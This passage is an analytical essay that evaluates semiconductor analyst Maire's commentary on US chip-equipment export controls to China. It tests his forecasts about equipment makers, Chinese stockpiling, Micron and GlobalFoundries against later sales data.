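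Licensing turned out to matter a great deal. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, called the government's licensing of equipment "surprisingly loose" after October 2022 and judged that China's advanced chipmaking had suffered less than people first expected. He pointed to the processor SMIC made for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. It was a 7-nanometre chip, two nodes behind the 3-nanometre chips TSMC was making for Apple that year. Maire's estimate of the gap therefore held up better than his claim that the rules only reflected it.

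### Taiwan and other forms of retaliation

Maire wondered whether the rules might provoke China into encircling Taiwan, but concluded that they would not. China understood, he wrote, that taking Taiwan by force would destroy the island's chip capacity. Even if troops captured the fabs undamaged, production would stop within a few weeks because foreign equipment makers would no longer support it. Someone could also leave explosives under the lithography machines. He wrote that China therefore had "no choice but to peacefully embrace Taiwan".

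The technical part of this argument had a precedent in Jinhua, a Chinese DRAM maker that came to a halt after its American suppliers left in 2018. On 16 October, Maire cited it as evidence that fabs soon fail without spare parts and service. TSMC's fabs rely on the same suppliers for far more complex machines.

Maire's political conclusion is weaker. He showed that China could not profit from seizing the fabs, but a government might invade for reasons that have nothing to do with chips. He also did not discuss how the export rules could weaken the deterrent he described. If China can buy less from Taiwan's most advanced fabs in peacetime, it has less to lose if a war destroys them.

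He had also raised Taiwan in his 2020 talk, comparing it to Hong Kong. Someone replying in Nenni's *Will China Beat US in Chips?*, the forum thread about the talk, disagreed that China would take control of Taiwan and TSMC, arguing that chips were too important to the whole world. The two positions may be consistent if Maire meant that China would absorb the island by political pressure, as it had Hong Kong, rather than by invasion.

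He worried more about economic retaliation. China could withhold rare earths, which it supplied so cheaply that mines elsewhere had been unable to compete. It could also block exports of parts for American machines, and he gave the example of Advanced Energy, which made power supplies for chip equipment in China. Without those power supplies, Applied and Lam might be unable to build machines for customers in any country. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths.

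### His forecast and the following quarters

Maire had been negative on equipment shares for more than nine months before the rules, mainly because he expected the economy and the chip cycle to weaken. After they came out, he told investors to avoid shares that merely looked cheap and predicted that 2023 would be "a significantly down year". On 16 October he added that companies would cut their projections for the December quarter, with revenue cuts of about 20% "in some cases".

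TSMC had just reduced its 2022 capital spending from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion (Wu, 2022, *TSMC cuts capital spending 10% in a warning for tech sector*). Micron and Intel were cutting too, so China would be only one of several causes of any fall in equipment sales after October, and Maire did not try to separate them.

The first results were mixed. On 19 October Lam reported revenue of $5.07 billion, up 18%, for a quarter that had ended before the rules. ASML expected a "fairly limited" effect, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Week In Review*, and its shares rose more than 8% that day (Air Freight News, 2022). Meanwhile, Applied, Lam and KLA had stopped their employees from working with China's leading memory maker. In November Applied reported $6.7 billion for its October quarter, which Maire called good numbers, "already adjusted for China" (SemiWiki). He thought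 its large order backlog would soften the decline.

Maire had the size of the drop about right for two of the three companies, but he expected the 20% cuts in the December quarter, which was a quarter too soon. Lam's revenue rose to about $5.3 billion that quarter, then fell 27% to about $3.9 billion in the March quarter of 2023. KLA's fell 18% over the same period, from about $3.0 billion to $2.4 billion. Applied, which had a broader range of customers and a backlog, stayed between $6.6 billion and $6.8 billion through April.

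By January, he was emphasising the memory slump more than China. After two suppliers of parts to the equipment makers had warned of a bad quarter and blamed memory, he called Lam the "poster child" for the slump and described China as an additional problem. The industry as a whole did not have the "significantly down year" he had predicted. Worldwide equipment sales fell only about 1% in 2023, to $106 billion by SEMI's count, because Chinese chipmakers bought far more machines than they had the year before.

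## His 2023 argument that sanctions on China had backfired

Chinese purchases supported equipment sales in 2023, but to Maire they looked like the start of a disaster for chipmakers outside China. In *The Coming China Chipocalypse*, a column of 15 November, Maire (2023) argued that American sanctions had backfired. He wrote that fear of further restrictions had driven Chinese chipmakers to buy more machines than they needed, and that the chips from those machines would take business from American companies.

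### How the machines lead to a glut

Maire started from the equipment makers' latest quarterly results. China had provided 48% of Lam's business, 46% of ASML's and 43% of KLA's. He expected a similar share at Applied, and the following February he put it at 45%. He concluded that China was close to buying half the world's chip equipment. That was roughly true of these companies in that quarter, but China's share of worldwide equipment spending for all of 2023 was about a third. Chinese chipmakers spent $35.5 billion on equipment that year, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

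He then explained the buying by saying that the United States had "scared" China into ordering machines it would not otherwise have bought. Ordering extra machines is reasonable for a chipmaker that expects to lose access to its suppliers, because an idle machine costs money, but a fab that cannot get a machine it needs may never open.

Maire next argued that chip demand is "somewhat of a zero sum game". Some customers use more memory when it gets cheaper, but a carmaker does not build more cars because a chip costs less. He therefore expected most chips from the new Chinese fabs to replace chips made in the United States, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere. He compared this to China buying half the world's steel mills, and pointed to solar cells and LEDs as industries that Chinese capacity had already "decimated".

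Finally, he argued that a glut could push chip prices down to marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip in a fab that already exists. In a made-up example, suppose a finished wafer costs $400 in materials, labour and power, plus $600 for its share of the cost of the machines. A glut could push the price of that wafer's chips down to $400 in total, which would cover none of the cost of the machines.

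| Price per wafer | Profit or loss if the fab runs | Loss if the fab stands idle |
|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $100 profit | $600 |
| $700 | $300 loss | $600 |
| $400 | $600 loss | $600 |

At a price of $700 the fab loses money, but it would lose twice as much by stopping, because it has already paid for the machines. Shutting down makes sense only below $400. Every other fab faces the same choice, so production stays high and the price can keep falling towards $400.

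This reasoning applies to Micron as much as to a Chinese company. But Maire thought Chinese companies would accept such prices for longer, because they cared about market share rather than quarterly earnings. They might also keep adding capacity. A company that needs a profit will not buy new machines unless it expects a price above $1,000, because it has not yet spent the $600, but a company with state support might. Maire also wrote that Chinese customers paid more for machines than TSMC, Samsung or Intel did. If so, their machines would cost more than $600 a wafer, but that would not stop them from running the fab once they had bought the machines.

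He named Micron and GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, as the companies most at risk. Micron sold a commodity, standard memory chips that buyers could hardly tell from those of its competitors. GlobalFoundries had stopped developing new nodes, and SMIC had overtaken it by making a 7-nanometre chip. Maire thought Intel was safer because it still competed at the leading edge. He estimated that China probably provided more than half of the equipment makers' profits. He expected these companies to gain for a time but suffer later as China learned to build its own machines. Within the United States, he wrote, California would win at the expense of New York and Idaho, where GlobalFoundries and Micron had fabs or planned to build them.

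### Looser controls or tighter ones?

Maire's other columns show that he wanted tighter controls, but the November column on its own could support ending the sanctions. If fear of losing access caused the buying, removing the threat would remove the reason to stockpile.

Maire made this argument most fully two months earlier, after Huawei's phone with SMIC's 7-nanometre chip went on sale. In *Has U.S. already lost Chip war to China?*, Maire (2023) blamed American failure on "lack of resolve and bad technology assumptions". Officials had assumed that a chipmaker without EUV machines could not get past 14 or 10 nanometres. SMIC instead used multiple passes on DUV machines, helped by the advanced deposition, etch and inspection machines that American companies were still shipping to China in large numbers. Maire concluded that "the real sanction would be across the board", covering those machines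 as well as lithography.

He also wanted a limit that inspectors could check. EUV and DUV lithography machines are easy to tell apart, but in other types of equipment an advanced machine may differ from a basic one only by a "software switch". Maire thought the only sure method was to restrict Chinese fabs to machines for 200-millimetre wafers, the size the industry used before it moved to 300 millimetres. Anyone can see which size a machine takes. But this rule would be far stricter than the October 2022 controls, which were not meant to restrict older chips. Fabs with 200-millimetre wafers mostly make chips at 90 nanometres or above, so China would lose access to new machines for much of its ordinary production as well as its most advanced.

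Maire had an answer to the objection that this would ruin the equipment makers. When Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the American restrictions, he wrote that machines not sold to China would be sold elsewhere, because someone would make the chips if people wanted them (SemiWiki's *US, Japan & Dutch agree to embargo some China chip equip*). That may be true over many years, but in the short run it conflicts with his November column, where he wrote that the equipment industry would be "cut in half" without China.

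His earlier writing was just as hawkish. In May 2023, days after China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, Maire urged the United States to respond "Tit-for-Tat and then some" and to "Chop Chinese Chips". But he considered the threat to Micron overblown because memory, like petroleum, was a zero-sum market. Presumably he meant that Chinese customers who avoided Micron would have to buy from Samsung or SK Hynix, leaving other customers for Micron. By November he was using the same idea to argue that Micron was in serious danger. The two positions are compatible because a boycott only changes who buys from whom, while new fabs add to the total supply.

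In the May column he also accused the equipment makers of hypocrisy for seeking CHIPS Act subsidies while moving business and jobs to Asia. He was right about the move to Asia. Applied's Singapore site handled roughly half of its worldwide production, according to CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, and Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Whether this is hypocrisy depends on what the subsidies were for, since a company that makes machines in Singapore can still have a fair case for public money to do research in California. In August 2024 Maire noted that Applied seemed unlikely to get that money.

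Maire (2024), in *More Headwinds*, called it "insanely stupid" to bring chip production back to the United States while equipment production left. He asked whether the government would force the equipment makers to return, and suggested that a tariff on imported machines might be one way. He warned investors that returning would be expensive and would reduce their profits, so he was not simply arguing for what would help the shares he followed.

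In October 2025, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, warned that China could come to dominate both older and leading-edge chips. Days later, Maire (2025) complained in *SEMICON West AZ* that Congress had woken up "long after cows are gone", which suggests that he did not want fewer restrictions.

His calls for tighter controls also explain how sanctions could be too weak to stop China but frightening enough to make it stockpile. The 2022 rules encouraged buying because they left most machines on sale while giving Chinese chipmakers good reason to expect more restrictions. A sudden, complete ban would give them no time to stockpile, but the United States would find it hard to impose one by surprise because it would first have to persuade Japan and the Netherlands.

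### The Applied investigation

Four days after the backfire column, Maire had what looked like further proof that restricted equipment was still reaching China. Reuters had reported a criminal investigation into whether Applied sent machines to SMIC through South Korea without the required licences. In *AMAT- Facing Criminal Charges for China Exports*, Maire (2023) expected the government to make an example of any offender, with fines possibly in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

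His estimate of the fine was good. In February 2026 Applied and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty the Commerce Department's export control bureau had ever imposed, according to BIS (2026). The case concerned 56 shipments or attempted shipments of ion implanters between November 2020 and July 2022. His headline was wrong because Applied was under investigation, not facing charges. The government appears not to have brought any, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026).

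The case is weaker evidence for his argument than he thought. His main complaint in September was that the October 2022 rules allowed too much, but all the shipments took place before those rules and broke an earlier restriction on SMIC, so they show only that enforcement was slow.

### Did sanctions cause the buying?

China's spending on equipment was already growing quickly before October 2022. It rose from $12.0 billion in 2019 to $21.8 billion in 2021, according to Federal Reserve figures. Spending then barely changed in 2022, at $22.4 billion, before jumping 59% in 2023.

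The jump fits Maire's explanation, and the earlier growth does not rule it out. Washington had restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so Chinese companies had reason to worry before the broader rules arrived. Another possible cause is the delivery of older orders, which probably made up some of the Chinese purchases of 2023. In November 2022 Applied still had a growing backlog and a shortage of parts, as Maire reported at the time. When memory makers and TSMC cut their spending, equipment makers could deliver sooner to the customers who still wanted machines.

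The cuts elsewhere also raised China's share of sales. In the quarter when China accounted for 48% of Lam's revenue, that revenue was $3.48 billion, according to SemiWiki, so Lam sold about $1.7 billion to China. A year earlier its revenue was $5.07 billion. If China then accounted for about a third, as it had over the previous year, Lam's Chinese sales were also about $1.7 billion. Nearly all the rise in China's share would then be due to other customers cutting their purchases by almost half. Lam's 48% is therefore poor evidence of panic buying, though Lam may be unusual because it had stopped working with China's leading memory maker.

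In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the Washington think tank CSIS addresses a related claim, that controls push China to replace foreign machines with its own. It points out that this was already official Chinese policy before April 2018, when the first Trump administration cut off chip sales to the telecommunications company ZTE. This counts against blaming sanctions for China's equipment industry, but it does less to weaken the main argument of Maire's column, which was that China bought extra foreign machines. A country can want independence for years and still rush to stock up when it might lose a supplier. In December 2019, nearly three years before the rules he blamed, Maire himself expected China to disrupt the DRAM market, so even by his own account sanctions could only have made an existing problem worse.

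In November 2025, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, argued to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) that equipment controls had slowed China, but not enough. He and Maire would both tighten the controls, but they disagree about whether the existing ones were better than having none.

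Much of that disagreement arises because the two men measured different things. McGuire was judging whether China could make advanced chips, which the controls were meant to prevent. In November 2023 Maire was counting machines and worrying about cheap, ordinary chips. Sanctions could have slowed SMIC's move to newer nodes while also causing Chinese companies to build too many fabs for older ones. That would have been a damaging side effect, but not "exactly the opposite effect" to the one intended. Maire's best evidence on advanced chips was SMIC's 7-nanometre processor, which he placed about five years behind TSMC. It showed that the controls had not stopped China, but to show that they had helped China, he would have needed a reason to think SMIC would be further behind without them.

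### China's share after 2023

Chinese buying stayed high through 2024. The House committee found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion that year with the five largest equipment makers, 66% more than in 2022 and nearly 39% of the five companies' revenue, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Lawmakers Say China Bought Nearly $40B in Chipmaking Gear* (2025).

Then China's share began to fall. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that it had dropped from 45% to 31% in a year at Applied. At KLA it fell from 44% to 30% in a year. By the June quarter of 2026 it was 26% at both Lam and KLA, 30.4% at Tokyo Electron and 14% at ASML, counting only machine sales, according to Weiss Ratings' *China's Chip Industry Gets a Boost from U.S. Trade Limits*.

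Worldwide equipment sales rose 15% in 2025 (Semiconductor Packaging News), so China's share would have fallen even if its spending had stayed the same. But sales to China by Japan's five largest equipment makers also fell, by 10% in the year to March 2026.

Maire's stockpiling theory would predict a drop after a rush. He had seen signs of one in November 2024, when SMIC said that equipment orders would fall because there was too much capacity for older chips. Maire wrote that China was "up to their eyeballs in equipment" and had not yet switched all of it on. But tighter export rules would also reduce sales, as would competition from Chinese equipment makers, whose revenue reached a record in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

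Comparing KLA with Lam gives a rough idea of how much that competition matters. According to Weiss Ratings, Chinese companies are furthest behind in inspection and measurement, KLA's field, and much closer in etch, Lam's main business. If Chinese machines had caused most of the decline, China's share of business should have fallen far less at KLA than at Lam, but it fell from 43% to 26% at KLA and from 48% to 26% at Lam. Competition may explain the difference, but something that affected both companies must have caused most of the fall. Maire's warning that equipment makers would eventually suffer from Chinese rivals could still come true, although their record sales show no sign of it yet.

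### Micron and GlobalFoundries

Maire's forecast for Micron was badly wrong. He expected Chinese memory chips to lengthen the slump or cause a second one, and advised investors that Micron carried "significant longer term risk". Instead, its revenue rose by almost half in its 2025 financial year, to about $37 billion. Micron was worth less than $100 billion when Maire wrote. By 2026 it was a trillion-dollar company with margins above 75%, according to Parekh in the technology newsletter *AI*.

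The main reason was demand from AI data centres. Memory makers moved production from standard chips to more profitable ones such as HBM, which left fewer standard chips for everyone else. Evertiq's *Memory is no longer a commodity* (2026) reported an estimate that supply fell 9% short of demand in 2025 and that the shortage would not ease before 2027. A Micron executive blamed high prices on data centre growth and an industry-wide shortage (PC Gamer's *Micron says it's not to blame for its high memory prices*).

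Maire had mentioned high-bandwidth memory in the column only as a small exception in a market of interchangeable chips. He did not consider that it might take so much manufacturing capacity that the interchangeable chips would run short too. The shortage also removed the basis for his zero-sum argument, because when customers cannot get enough memory, a Chinese chip goes to someone who would otherwise have gone without, and Micron still sells everything it makes.

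Chinese supply could still be costing Micron money. Without it, memory prices might have been even higher, and China's new fabs will keep running when demand weakens. China's memory makers are still expanding. DIGITIMES's *News tagged memory chips* (2025) reported that in October 2025 YMTC, which makes flash memory, was planning a third fab, and the DRAM maker CXMT was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $42 billion. Micron evidently takes the threat seriously. TrendForce reported that it has pressed Congress for tighter controls on equipment sales to China, and that the equipment makers have pushed back. Maire had described this conflict of interest in 2023, when he subtitled his column "Chips versus Equipment".

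His predictions about Micron's factories were no better than his prediction about its profits. In 2023 he thought Chinese capacity might delay the need for new American fabs indefinitely. A year later he called Micron's planned fab in Clay, New York, "likely toast", this time mainly for political reasons. Micron broke ground there in January 2026 (Chen, in *Incentives out, tariffs in*).

GlobalFoundries is a better test of the 2023 argument, because it makes older types of chip and gained much less from AI. Its revenue fell from $8.1 billion in 2022 to about $6.75 billion in 2024, and was about $6.8 billion in 2025. This is much closer to what Maire expected, and SMIC's warning about excess capacity in the same part of the market supports him. But about half of the fall came in 2023, before most of the machines China had recently bought could have been producing chips, and weak demand for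 phones and other electronics would have hurt GlobalFoundries even without new competition. The company also announced a $16 billion American expansion in June 2025, but Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, attributed that year's wave of such plans to subsidies and government pressure, so the announcement is weak evidence of how many more chips GlobalFoundries expected to sell.
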